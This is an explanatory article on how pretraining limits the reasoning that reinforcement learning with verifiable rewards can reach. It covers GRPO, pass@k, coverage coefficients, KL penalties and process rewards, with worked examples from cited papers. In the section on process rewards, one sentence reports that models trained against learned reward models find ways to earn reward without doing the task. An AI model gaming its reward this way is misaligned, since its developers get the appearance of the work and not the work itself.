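# How pretraining limits the ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning can reach

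## What do pretraining and reinforcement learning each do to a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build today's reasoning models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of documents, most of them written by people. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own attempts at problems, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. Much of language models' progress in mathematics and programming since 2024 came from reinforcement learning.

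Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining because it can only reward what the model produces, and at first everything the model produces comes from pretraining. If a line of reasoning appears in none of the sampled attempts, reinforcement learning cannot reward it. Pretraining on human text may therefore limit which ways of reasoning reinforcement learning can reach, though researchers disagree about how tight the limit is. Their disagreement bears on the forecast that models under heavy reinforcement learning will come to think in ways no human would recognise.

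### Responses and their probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

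$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ is the network's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this chain of thought is part of $y$. So the formula assigns a probability to each way of reaching an answer, as well as to the answer itself.

For example, one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, is to find how many pairs of integers $(x,y)$, both between −100 and 100, satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The answer is 117. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses to this problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. About 4% of them ended in 117, so the model's probability of ending a response some other way is about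 96%.

Pretraining is what puts the probability there in the first place. It searches for the parameters that make the training text as likely as possible, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes as minimising the negative log-likelihood:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[-\log p_\theta(s)\right]$$

where $D$ is the collection of documents. In practice the model pays a penalty at each token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Nothing in this objective favours truth or valid proof. If people who write about quadratic equations often make a particular slip, a well-fitted model gives that slip its share of the probability.

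During pretraining, the model always predicts the next token of an existing document, while during generation it continues its own output. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes these as two uses of the same statistical model, where pretraining estimates the conditional probabilities and generation repeatedly samples from them.

A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet trained by reward. Its pretraining prior is the probability it gives to each possible response, and so to each way of reasoning. The function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities never outputs an exact zero, so every possible response has some probability, however tiny. A claim that a base model "lacks" a solution can therefore only mean that the solution is too rare to turn up. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues,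 2025) points out that even a program drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of samples. The number is astronomical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible responses of just 100 tokens.

### One step of training by reward

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, and the goal of training is to raise its expected reward. Older methods took the reward from a second neural network trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that network with a function that verifies the answer, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For mathematics, the function compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs the program against tests. On the AIME puzzle, a response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 117 and 0 otherwise.

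The link between a reward and a change in the parameters is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y$ more likely, and the reward $r$ weights that move. The average is over responses that the model itself samples, so the pretraining prior affects the update. A brilliant solution with a probability of one in a billion contributes almost nothing to the average because the model almost never samples it.

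Most experiments on RLVR use the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One training step goes as follows.

The model first generates a group of $G$ complete responses, or rollouts, to the same question. When DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports, each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The checker then gives every rollout its reward $r_i$. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, which yields the rollout's advantage:

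$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Finally, the update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in a single update.

Four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 have advantages 1, −1, 1, −1. If only one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 1/16, the success gets an advantage of about +3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. Training therefore reinforces a rare success strongly, but only when one appears in the group.

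When a question's rollouts all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the algorithm sets all the advantages to zero. The question then has no effect on the parameters through the reward, and the computation used for its rollouts is wasted. According to *Reasoning Arena* (2026), all-wrong groups are very common early in training, while the model is weak, and all-correct groups become more common as it improves. The training recipe in *DAPO* (2025) discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until the batch contains only questions with mixed results.

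*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts is mixed, with both successes and failures, as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the probability that each rollout succeeds. For the AIME puzzle, with $p$ at 4% and 16 rollouts, the chance is a little under one half, which is plenty to learn from. With $p$ at 0.1%, it falls to 1.6%, and most of the compute goes to sampling groups with no success.

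GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout, whether or not the token helped, so it can't isolate which part of a successful rollout made it succeed. It can still reinforce useful features because it compares rollouts within a group. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, worked out how this comparison affects any single feature of a response. The update favours the feature if it is more common among the successes than among the failures on the same prompt. Suppose four of 16 rollouts on the puzzle are right, three of those four factor the equation, and only three of the 12 wrong ones do. Factoring then appears in 75% of successes and 25% of failures, so the update raises its probability, even though nobody labelled factoring as a feature.

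Many versions of the objective also penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point. Clay and colleagues say this penalty is why training by reward can be understood as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution, but it can't be the main reason. In the R1-Zero run, the penalty was small and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so it limited drift from a recent version of the model rather than from the starting point. Yue and colleagues dropped the penalty when they compared training algorithms. Every version still ties the model to its starting point by training it on its own samples.

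### What else can go into the recipe

The reward described so far is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A process reward scores each intermediate step instead. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, each token receives the scores of the steps that end at or after it. Suppose a rollout solves the AIME puzzle correctly except that it counts the pair (0, 0) twice and answers 118. An outcome reward gives this rollout 0, the same as gibberish, while a process reward can give credit for the steps before the mistake.

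Steps are hard to score reliably. Clay and colleagues used a second language model to give partial credit for any of five components of the known solution, which is feasible for one problem. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for both steps and final answers because, in large runs, the model being trained finds ways to earn reward without doing the task. DeepSeek instead used simple rules to check the answer and the format.

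Developers can also change the starting distribution before reinforcement learning begins. R1-Zero began directly from a base model, and its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the follow-up, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, a short round of supervised training called a cold start. DeepSeek also used distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to pass R1's reasoning on to several smaller models. In both procedures, the model imitates text that it might rarely or never have sampled itself, whereas reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples. Crediting a model's new abilities to reinforcement learning alone is therefore risky when its training also included other methods.

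### Measuring what a model can produce

To find out whether reward has added anything, researchers need to know what the base model could already do if it had enough tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If a single response to some problem is correct with probability $p$, then all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

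$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model finds a solution once in a thousand attempts ($p=0.001$), its chance of solving the problem is 0.1% at $k=1$, about 23% at $k=256$, and about 64% at $k=1{,}024$. Anyone testing the model in the ordinary way, with one attempt, would conclude that it can't solve the problem.

| Success rate of one sample | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 17% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
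| 0.005 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |

The upper two rates are real results from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), for two programming problems given to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Across the paper's full set of 164 problems, one version of the model solved 28.8% with a single sample per problem, and a version with further training solved 77.5% with 100 samples per problem.

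In practice nobody knows $p$, and plugging an estimate into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$ of samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ among the $n$ would include at least one of them:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The average of this over all the problems is the reported pass@k.

At small $k$ the measure describes how a model ordinarily performs, while at large $k$ it comes closer to describing what the model can produce at all. A training run that lifts a problem's success rate from 0.001 to 0.5 multiplies the score at $k=1$ by 500, but at $k=1{,}024$ it only raises the score from 64% to nearly 100%. This is why the debate over what reward adds came to center on comparisons of base and trained models at large $k$. However, the measure records only whether the answer was right,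 not how the model reached it.

### Three meanings of "new"

That blind spot matters because arguments about whether reinforcement learning produces anything new often shift between different claims. A system's style of cognition is the recurring set of procedures, notation and intermediate concepts it uses to solve problems. Training can change a model's answers without changing its style of cognition. The AIME puzzle can show the difference.

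Suppose a base model usually factors the equation correctly but answers 118 because it counts (0, 0) twice. After training, it subtracts one and answers 117. This is a new answer, and the score goes from failure to success, but the reasoning is the same apart from one corrected habit. The model might even have memorised "117". *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remembering an answer from learning how to answer, and counts a model as generalising when it applies a familiar arithmetic procedure to a fresh problem. Generalising in that way still gives only a new answer in the sense used here.

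Now imagine a base model that always tests pairs one at a time. There are 40,401 of them, so it runs out of space and guesses. After training it writes

$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=(3x+2y)(4x-3y)=0$$

and sees that one factor or the other must be zero. The first gives 67 pairs, the second gives 51, they share (0, 0), and $67+51-1=117$. This is a new procedure. It is new to the model, that is. Any good mathematics student would recognise it at once.

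A procedure can also be new because it combines old steps into one. Abdulsalam and colleagues built an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules in which a model might learn separately that "ae" becomes "c" and that "bc" becomes "a". It can then turn "bae" into "a" in two steps. If the model starts rewriting "bae" as "a" directly, it has a step that its pretraining never contained. The researchers could establish this because they had generated all of the pretraining data. They note that with an ordinary language model, it is usually unclear whether a behaviour was absent from the base model, merely improbable, or already in the training text.

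The last possibility is that the trained model uses a new medium or a new set of concepts, and gets to 117 by a route that a mathematician couldn't follow. The working might be in a private notation, or exist only as numbers inside the network. Or it might use a property of equations that no human has ever identified. A person could still check that 117 is right without knowing why the method works. Forecasts of alien cognition predict a style of cognition that skilled humans would not recognise and could not readily follow. A long list of new answers is not evidence for these forecasts, because they require a new medium, new concepts, or a new procedure so strange that it amounts to the same thing.

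An outcome reward doesn't distinguish between these cases. An answer of 117 gets a reward of 1, whether the model reached it by factoring, a lucky guess or a method no human has thought of. The reward by itself therefore neither favours human reasoning nor rules out non-human reasoning, and which kind gets reinforced depends largely on which routes turn up in the samples. *DeepSeek-R1* gives as a reason for leaving human demonstrations out of R1-Zero's training that they prevent the exploration of "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". But R1-Zero started from a pretrained base model, so it still had the prior from pretraining even without those few thousand human examples.

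Yue and colleagues call such priors a double-edged sword. With $10^{500}$ possible responses, sampling would find none that get a reward if the prior did not steer it towards sensible text. But this also keeps the samples close to responses the prior already makes likely, and most samples that stray are nonsense and get no reward.

The mathematics alone doesn't show that the limit is this firm. An update changes parameters that all responses share, so making one response more likely also changes the probability of others that the model has never sampled. After many updates, a response that began with a probability of one in a billion might become common. A model's current success rate also doesn't determine how much it can improve. Mao and colleagues took two snapshots from the training of a single model, both with 3.5% accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems, and gave them the same further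 training with rewards for correct answers. The best runs reached 8.5% from one snapshot and 55% from the other. Experiments are needed to find out which of a new answer, a new procedure or a new medium of thought reward can reach from a given starting distribution, and how much training each would take.

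## How hard is it for reward alone to find an answer the model almost never gives?

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the first success comes after $1/p$ attempts on average. Until then, the outcome reward is zero for every rollout, so training has nothing to reinforce. Most of the theory about how pretraining limits reinforcement learning starts from this waiting time and deals with what could shorten it.

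Suppose a training run samples 16 rollouts for each of 48 prompts, or 768 rollouts per step. If some way of reasoning would solve every prompt, but the base model uses it only once in a million responses, the first success takes about 1,300 steps on average. That is slow but feasible, given that DeepSeek's R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps. The estimate is generous, though, because it assumes the method works on every prompt. If it works on only one of the 48, just 16 rollouts per step could succeed, and the average wait is 62,500 steps. Much rarer responses are practically out of reach. The R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, so a response with a probability of one in a billion would have had about a 0.5% chance of appearing at all.

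After the first success, later ones can come faster. If an update raises the probability of each token by 0.1%, a 1,000-token response becomes 2.7 times as likely. If every success doubled $p$, each wait would be half as long as the one before, and all the later waits together would last no longer than the first.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, extend the waiting time to a whole set of prompts. Their measure of a model $\pi$ is the average wait for a best-possible response:

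$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of responses to prompt $x$ with the highest reward. A large value means poor coverage. The hardest prompts dominate it. If a model solves half its prompts every second try and the other half once in a million tries, the average wait is about 500,000, even though half the prompts are easy.

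### Long solutions and rewarded steps

The probability of a complete solution can easily be very small, because it is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Suppose a solution has eight steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1, given that the earlier ones are right. A complete solution then has probability $0.1^8$, so the model needs 100 million attempts on average to receive an outcome reward once.

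Now suppose a checker rewards each correct step. The model needs about ten tries to find the first step, keeps it, needs about ten more for the second, and so on, for a total of about 80 tries for all eight steps. A ninth step would multiply the number of tries by ten under the outcome reward but add only about ten under the process reward.

These are tries at single steps, and the comparison assumes that the checker can recognise a correct step before the solution is finished and that training can build on a correct beginning without losing it. The example also assumes that every step is equally hard. If seven steps are routine and the eighth is an idea that the model has once in 100 million tries, rewarding each step barely reduces the number of tries needed. A process reward helps with long chains in which the model can find each step separately, but it doesn't help much with a single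 step that the model almost never takes, as a truly foreign idea would be.

### When rewards barely vary

Finding a success is not enough if the model hardly learns from it. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, gave an early proof of this problem. For a single prompt $x$, they bounded the size of the expected update:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma\cdot\mathrm{STD}\left[r(x,y)\right]^{2/3}$$

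$V$ is the expected reward on the prompt, $L$ is the length of the response, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's scores change with its parameters. The last factor is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. If nearly all the responses earn the same reward, the update is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the policy gradient is the probability of success, $p$, times the average direction that makes successful responses more likely. Rare successes therefore have little effect on the expected update, even if the algorithm could compute it exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Supervised training doesn't have this problem, because it pushes the model towards a given text however unlikely the model is to produce it.

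Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards. In three of the seven, the model's outputs for many inputs all earned nearly the same reward, well below the best possible. Reinforcement learning barely improved the results on those inputs. Raising the learning rate didn't solve the problem, nor did sampling more randomly or adding a bonus for varied output. A short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning did help. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

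The theorem applies to any network that produces its probabilities in the usual way, so it is less idealised than most of the results below. But it covers only the gradient from one prompt. Training on other prompts may still raise the success rate on this one, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also slightly offsets the effect, but only in groups with at least one success.

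Clay and colleagues tested the dependence on $p$ by changing the prior. The task was to produce an exact film quotation beginning "life is like a box of chocolates". They gave some copies of each model supervised training on the quotation, then trained all the copies with a reward for the exact string.

| Model | Untouched: before reward | Untouched: after reward | With practice: before reward | With practice: after reward |
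|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The largest model did worst without practice and best with it, so the prior mattered here rather than the size of the network. Clay and colleagues attribute the failures to poor exploration. That is surely right for Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, but it is less clear for the two small models. A success rate of 0.48% means about one success in 200 attempts, which is not a long wait. The AIME problem gave a similar result. With a reward only for the right answer, the success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% and stalled, although nearly half of all groups of 16 attempts would have contained a success at the start. Something other than finding a first success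 held these runs back, plausibly weak gradients. One quotation and one mathematics problem are too few to establish a general threshold below which reward stops working.

### What a penalty for drifting would allow

With the penalty for drifting from a reference model written out, the training objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

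The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model $\pi$ from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which here is the base model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the base model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use to study models that train on their own judgements:

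$$\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

To get it, multiply the base model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide everything by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. With rewards of 0 and 1, the factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every correct response and 1 for every wrong one. If the base model succeeds with probability $p$, the ideal trained model succeeds with probability

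$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

| Base model's success rate | Average wait for one success | Best success rate with β = 0.1 | Best success rate with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 attempts | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million attempts | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion attempts | 0.002% | 33% |

For the one-in-a-million solution, $\beta=0.1$ multiplies its probability by about 22,000, which is too little to make it common, so the KL penalty itself is an obstacle. With $\beta=0.05$ the multiplier is about 485 million, and the ideal model solves the problem almost every time. But at either value the first success takes a million attempts on average, so the objective can strongly favour a solution that training has no practical way of finding. At small $\beta$, the KL penalty allows the trained model to depart enormously from the base model's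 habits, and the difficulty is finding the solution in the first place.

The formula also preserves the proportions of different ways of reasoning among correct responses, because it gives all of those responses the same multiplier. If a base model's correct solutions to the AIME puzzle use factoring 999 times for every time they use some bizarre method, the ideal trained model's correct solutions have the same ratio. An outcome reward with this penalty therefore gives an unfamiliar method an advantage over familiar ones only if it succeeds where they fail. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, a response with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero. *The Invisible Leash*, a 2025 paper by Fang Wu and colleagues, has a closely related support theorem.

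The formula assumes that the network can represent the ideal distribution and that training reaches it, but training may take a very long time to do so. In their 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues constructed a problem with one prompt where the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best response. They then ran the policy gradient with exact gradients, so that sampling luck played no part. The expected reward rose at every step, but the probability of the best response fell until it was exponentially small. The gradient almost vanished, and recovery took exponentially many steps. They call this coverage collapse. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent it, because the penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty counteracts the collapse only after most of it has happened.

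With a single prompt and rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. The collapse in this construction requires intermediate rewards, which let probability move towards responses that are good but not the best. In ordinary RLVR, something similar might happen across prompts, with easy ones improving at the expense of hard ones, but the theorem, which gives each response its own parameter, doesn't cover that case. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in real training because their example is so simple.

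Their remedy is to reset the reference regularly to the latest version of the model. Each stretch of training can then use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement, and over many stretches the model can still move far from the base model. They prove that how much sampling and training several such algorithms need depends on the base model's coverage. The proof again assumes a simplified model in which only a final linear layer learns. DeepSeek used the same method in practice when it replaced the reference every 400 steps during the R1-Zero run.

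### Scoring few answers, but sampling many

So far every sampled response also got a reward. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the two costs. One is data, the number of responses that somebody or something has to score. The other is computation, which they measure by the number of responses the algorithm samples. They relate both to the coverage coefficient:

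$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the largest factor by which the ideal trained model raises the probability of any response. In the one-in-a-million example with $\beta=0.05$, it is about 998,000, almost the same as the average wait. With the stronger penalty it is about 21,500, because the ideal model's own success rate is then just 2.2%.

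Their lower bound on computation goes as follows. An algorithm either scores at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless when there are exponentially many, or it draws a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right\}$$

where $d$ is the number of features with which the model describes a response. The proof hides one good response among a great many others. The algorithm can sample from the base model until that response turns up, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ attempts. Or it can try different parameter settings, hoping to hit one under which the response is common, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with $d$. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from the model at any parameter setting it likes.

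The amount of data needed, by contrast, doesn't have to depend on coverage, because the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of known features of the response. With 20 features and no noise, 20 suitably varied scored responses determine the weights, even if none of them is good. The weights are then enough to calculate the reward of any unscored response, including the best one. An earlier algorithm, XPO, exploits this, and the number of scores it needs grows with $d^2$ regardless of coverage, where $d$ is the number of features. However, an algorithm that can calculate the best response's reward still has to generate that response.

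Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, samples many pairs of responses from the base model but collects rewards only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs don't already cover. It then fits the reward weights and uses them to filter further samples. It needs only a modest number of rewards, but the number of samples grows with the coverage coefficient. This would help most where each reward requires a laboratory experiment or an afternoon of an expert's time. It helps little in school mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no effort and the algorithm still needs just as many samples.

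If the features give no such help, the amount of data needed also depends on coverage. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves this for an algorithm that can only draw responses and have complete ones scored. The rewarded responses form a hidden random set, chosen so that the coverage coefficient is at most $C$. With no more than $C/40$ scores, the algorithm has at most a one-in-four chance of seeing even one rewarded response. This is consistent with the result of Foster and colleagues, because in their setting a failed response carries information about the good ones through the shared features, while here it carries almost none. How much a language model can learn from failures therefore matters in real training, but the theorems only assume an answer.

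Foster and colleagues' model is also simplified. It freezes the features and trains only a linear layer on top of them, whereas reinforcement learning in practice usually changes the whole network. Their lower bound is also for the worst case, so it shows that at least one problem is this hard but doesn't show whether typical mathematics problems are.

Another of their theorems, which ruled out efficient algorithms that explore only with models of the simple linear kind, has lost its support. It relied on the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness. AI systems found faster algorithms in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The bound on sampling above doesn't use the hypothesis and still holds.

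Under a stronger assumption, fewer samples are enough. The coverage coefficient compares whole responses, but one can make the same comparison for each next token. If the ideal model never more than doubles the probability of a token, the factor for a whole response of 50 tokens can still reach $2^{50}$, about a quadrillion. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm for which the number of samples depends on the much smaller token-level factor. Using only outcome rewards, it works backwards from the ends of responses, returning to partial responses it has already visited and learning how promising they are. The ideal model must have the same simple linear form at every token, so that the value of a half-finished solution is easy to learn from the frozen features, which is a strong assumption for proofs.

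### How the cost depends on the accuracy wanted

The coverage coefficient depends on the single worst prompt. In practice a developer may be content to solve most of them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how the cost depends on the error rate $\varepsilon$ that one is willing to accept. They define the likelihood quantile of a base model $q$ as

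$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\left\{\alpha:\;\mathbb{P}_x\big(q(y^*(x)\mid x)\le\alpha\big)\le\varepsilon\right\}$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the one correct response to prompt $x$. Roughly, set aside the share $\varepsilon$ of prompts on which the base model does worst. The likelihood quantile is the lowest success rate among the rest.

Suppose a base model finds the answer at least 1% of the time on 90% of prompts and practically never on the other 10%. For $\varepsilon=0.2$, the quantile is at least 1%, so an error rate of 20% is feasible. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, it is practically zero, and reaching a 5% error rate would require solving some of the prompts that the base model almost never answers correctly.

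On prompts where the base model succeeds with probability $\alpha$, they prove that a version of the policy gradient reaches a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ with a number of reward queries of about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

leaving out logarithms. The margin $\gamma$ measures how clearly the features separate the correct next token from the others. The waiting time $1/\alpha$ is back, this time with a proof that training can do about as well as it suggests. As long as $\alpha$ shrinks no faster than some power of the response length $N$, the cost is polynomial, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count the prompt as within the base model's support. This is a version of effective support, because the model's probabilities are never exactly zero.

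Outside its support, the base model does no better than drawing tokens at random. With $k$ possible tokens at each position, its probability $\alpha$ of producing a correct answer of length $N$ is about $k^{-N}$, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with length. In the paper's synthetic test, $k$ is 32 and $N$ is 128, which gives about $5\times10^{192}$ attempts. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm with the same access to the base model and to outcome rewards can do much better.

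In that test, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu pretrained a small linear model on 32 clusters of prompts. On four of the clusters, the model's chance of a correct response was below $10^{-12}$. They then trained it for 4,000 steps with batches of 1,024. With outcome rewards, the success rate on those four clusters stayed at zero, while many of the others improved. This agrees with the theory, but the prompts in different clusters were almost unrelated by construction, so the model could learn little from one cluster that would help it solve another. Real mathematics problems share methods, so a model that learns a trick on an easy problem may become able to solve a harder one that it had never solved before.

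They also compared the language model Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. The trained model did better on most problems, but both models had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest ones. Each estimate is based on 64 responses. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a better than even chance of failing all 64 tries, so an estimate of zero doesn't show whether a problem is outside the support or just difficult.

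### The theoretical case for process rewards

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that with process rewards, the number of reward queries no longer has to grow exponentially with response length. Their algorithm first samples a complete response. If that fails, it builds a response one token at a time, redrawing each token until the checker confirms that the response so far is correct. Half the draws come from the base model and half are random. For $k$ possible tokens and a response of length $N$, the worst-case number of queries falls from about $k^N$ to about $Nk$, ignoring the margin and logarithms. With 32 possible tokens and a length of 128, $Nk$ is 4,096. When they gave the small linear model process rewards, its average success rate on the four hopeless clusters rose.

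The base model matters much less here. It only needs to give the correct next token a reasonable probability after a correct beginning, and if it doesn't, random guessing finds the token in about $k$ tries. A process reward could therefore lead a model to a response that had almost no probability after pretraining.

But the theorem assumes that each prompt has one correct response and that the checker can tell whether any partial response matches it. Someone with access to such a checker could use it to find the answer one token at a time, without a language model. The theorem therefore shows how efficiently training can absorb knowledge that the checker already contains. It doesn't explain where a checker for an unsolved problem would come from, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn one. This seriously limits what the theorem implies for forecasts of alien cognition. A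 checker that approves only steps on a human-written solution leads the model to a human solution. To lead the model to a different kind of solution, the checker would have to recognise progress along routes that no human has taken.

The dense reward that Clay and colleagues used on the AIME puzzle is similar. It gave partial credit for parts of the known solution and raised the success rate from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% with the outcome reward. Some of the resulting solutions combined partial steps in a different way from the reference solution, so the model wasn't simply learning to copy it. But partial credit doesn't always lead to a full solution. Another copy of the model, which they had trained to avoid the correct answer, earned more and more partial credit with the dense reward but still never answered correctly. These proofs don't show whether developers can supply such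 rewards for thousands of problems or get similar results with exploration bonuses.

### Where coverage comes from

All these results take the base model's coverage as given. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why predicting text should produce it. They measure how often a model badly underrates the responses in its training distribution $\pi_D$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\mathbb{P}_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

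Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the share of responses, drawn from the source of the training data, to which the pretrained model $\hat\pi$ gives less than about $1/N$ of their true probability. A smaller share means better coverage. They prove that a small share is necessary and sufficient for success with Best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best. They note that the need for coverage is less well understood for reinforcement learning.

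Pretraining tends to make this quantity small because its loss is logarithmic. A model that underrates a training document by a factor of a million incurs an extra loss of about 14 on that document. If it does this on many documents, its total loss is so high that some other setting of the parameters must fit the data better, and pretraining would have led to that setting instead. The added loss is greatest for the large misses that would make later sampling impractical. Small errors in each token's probability can still add up to a high loss over a long document, but they don't necessarily lead to poor coverage. In the main theorem, the bound on coverage doesn't depend explicitly on response length, while the usual measure of loss can grow in proportion to it.

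A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean a better starting point for reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the models kept matching the training distribution more closely by the usual measure, but their coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage was the better predictor of success for large numbers of samples.

The theorem assumes the network can represent the training distribution exactly and that pretraining finds the best fit. A separate result covers ordinary gradient training, again for the linear model with frozen features. In that setting, the dependence on length returns unless the algorithm rescales its updates.

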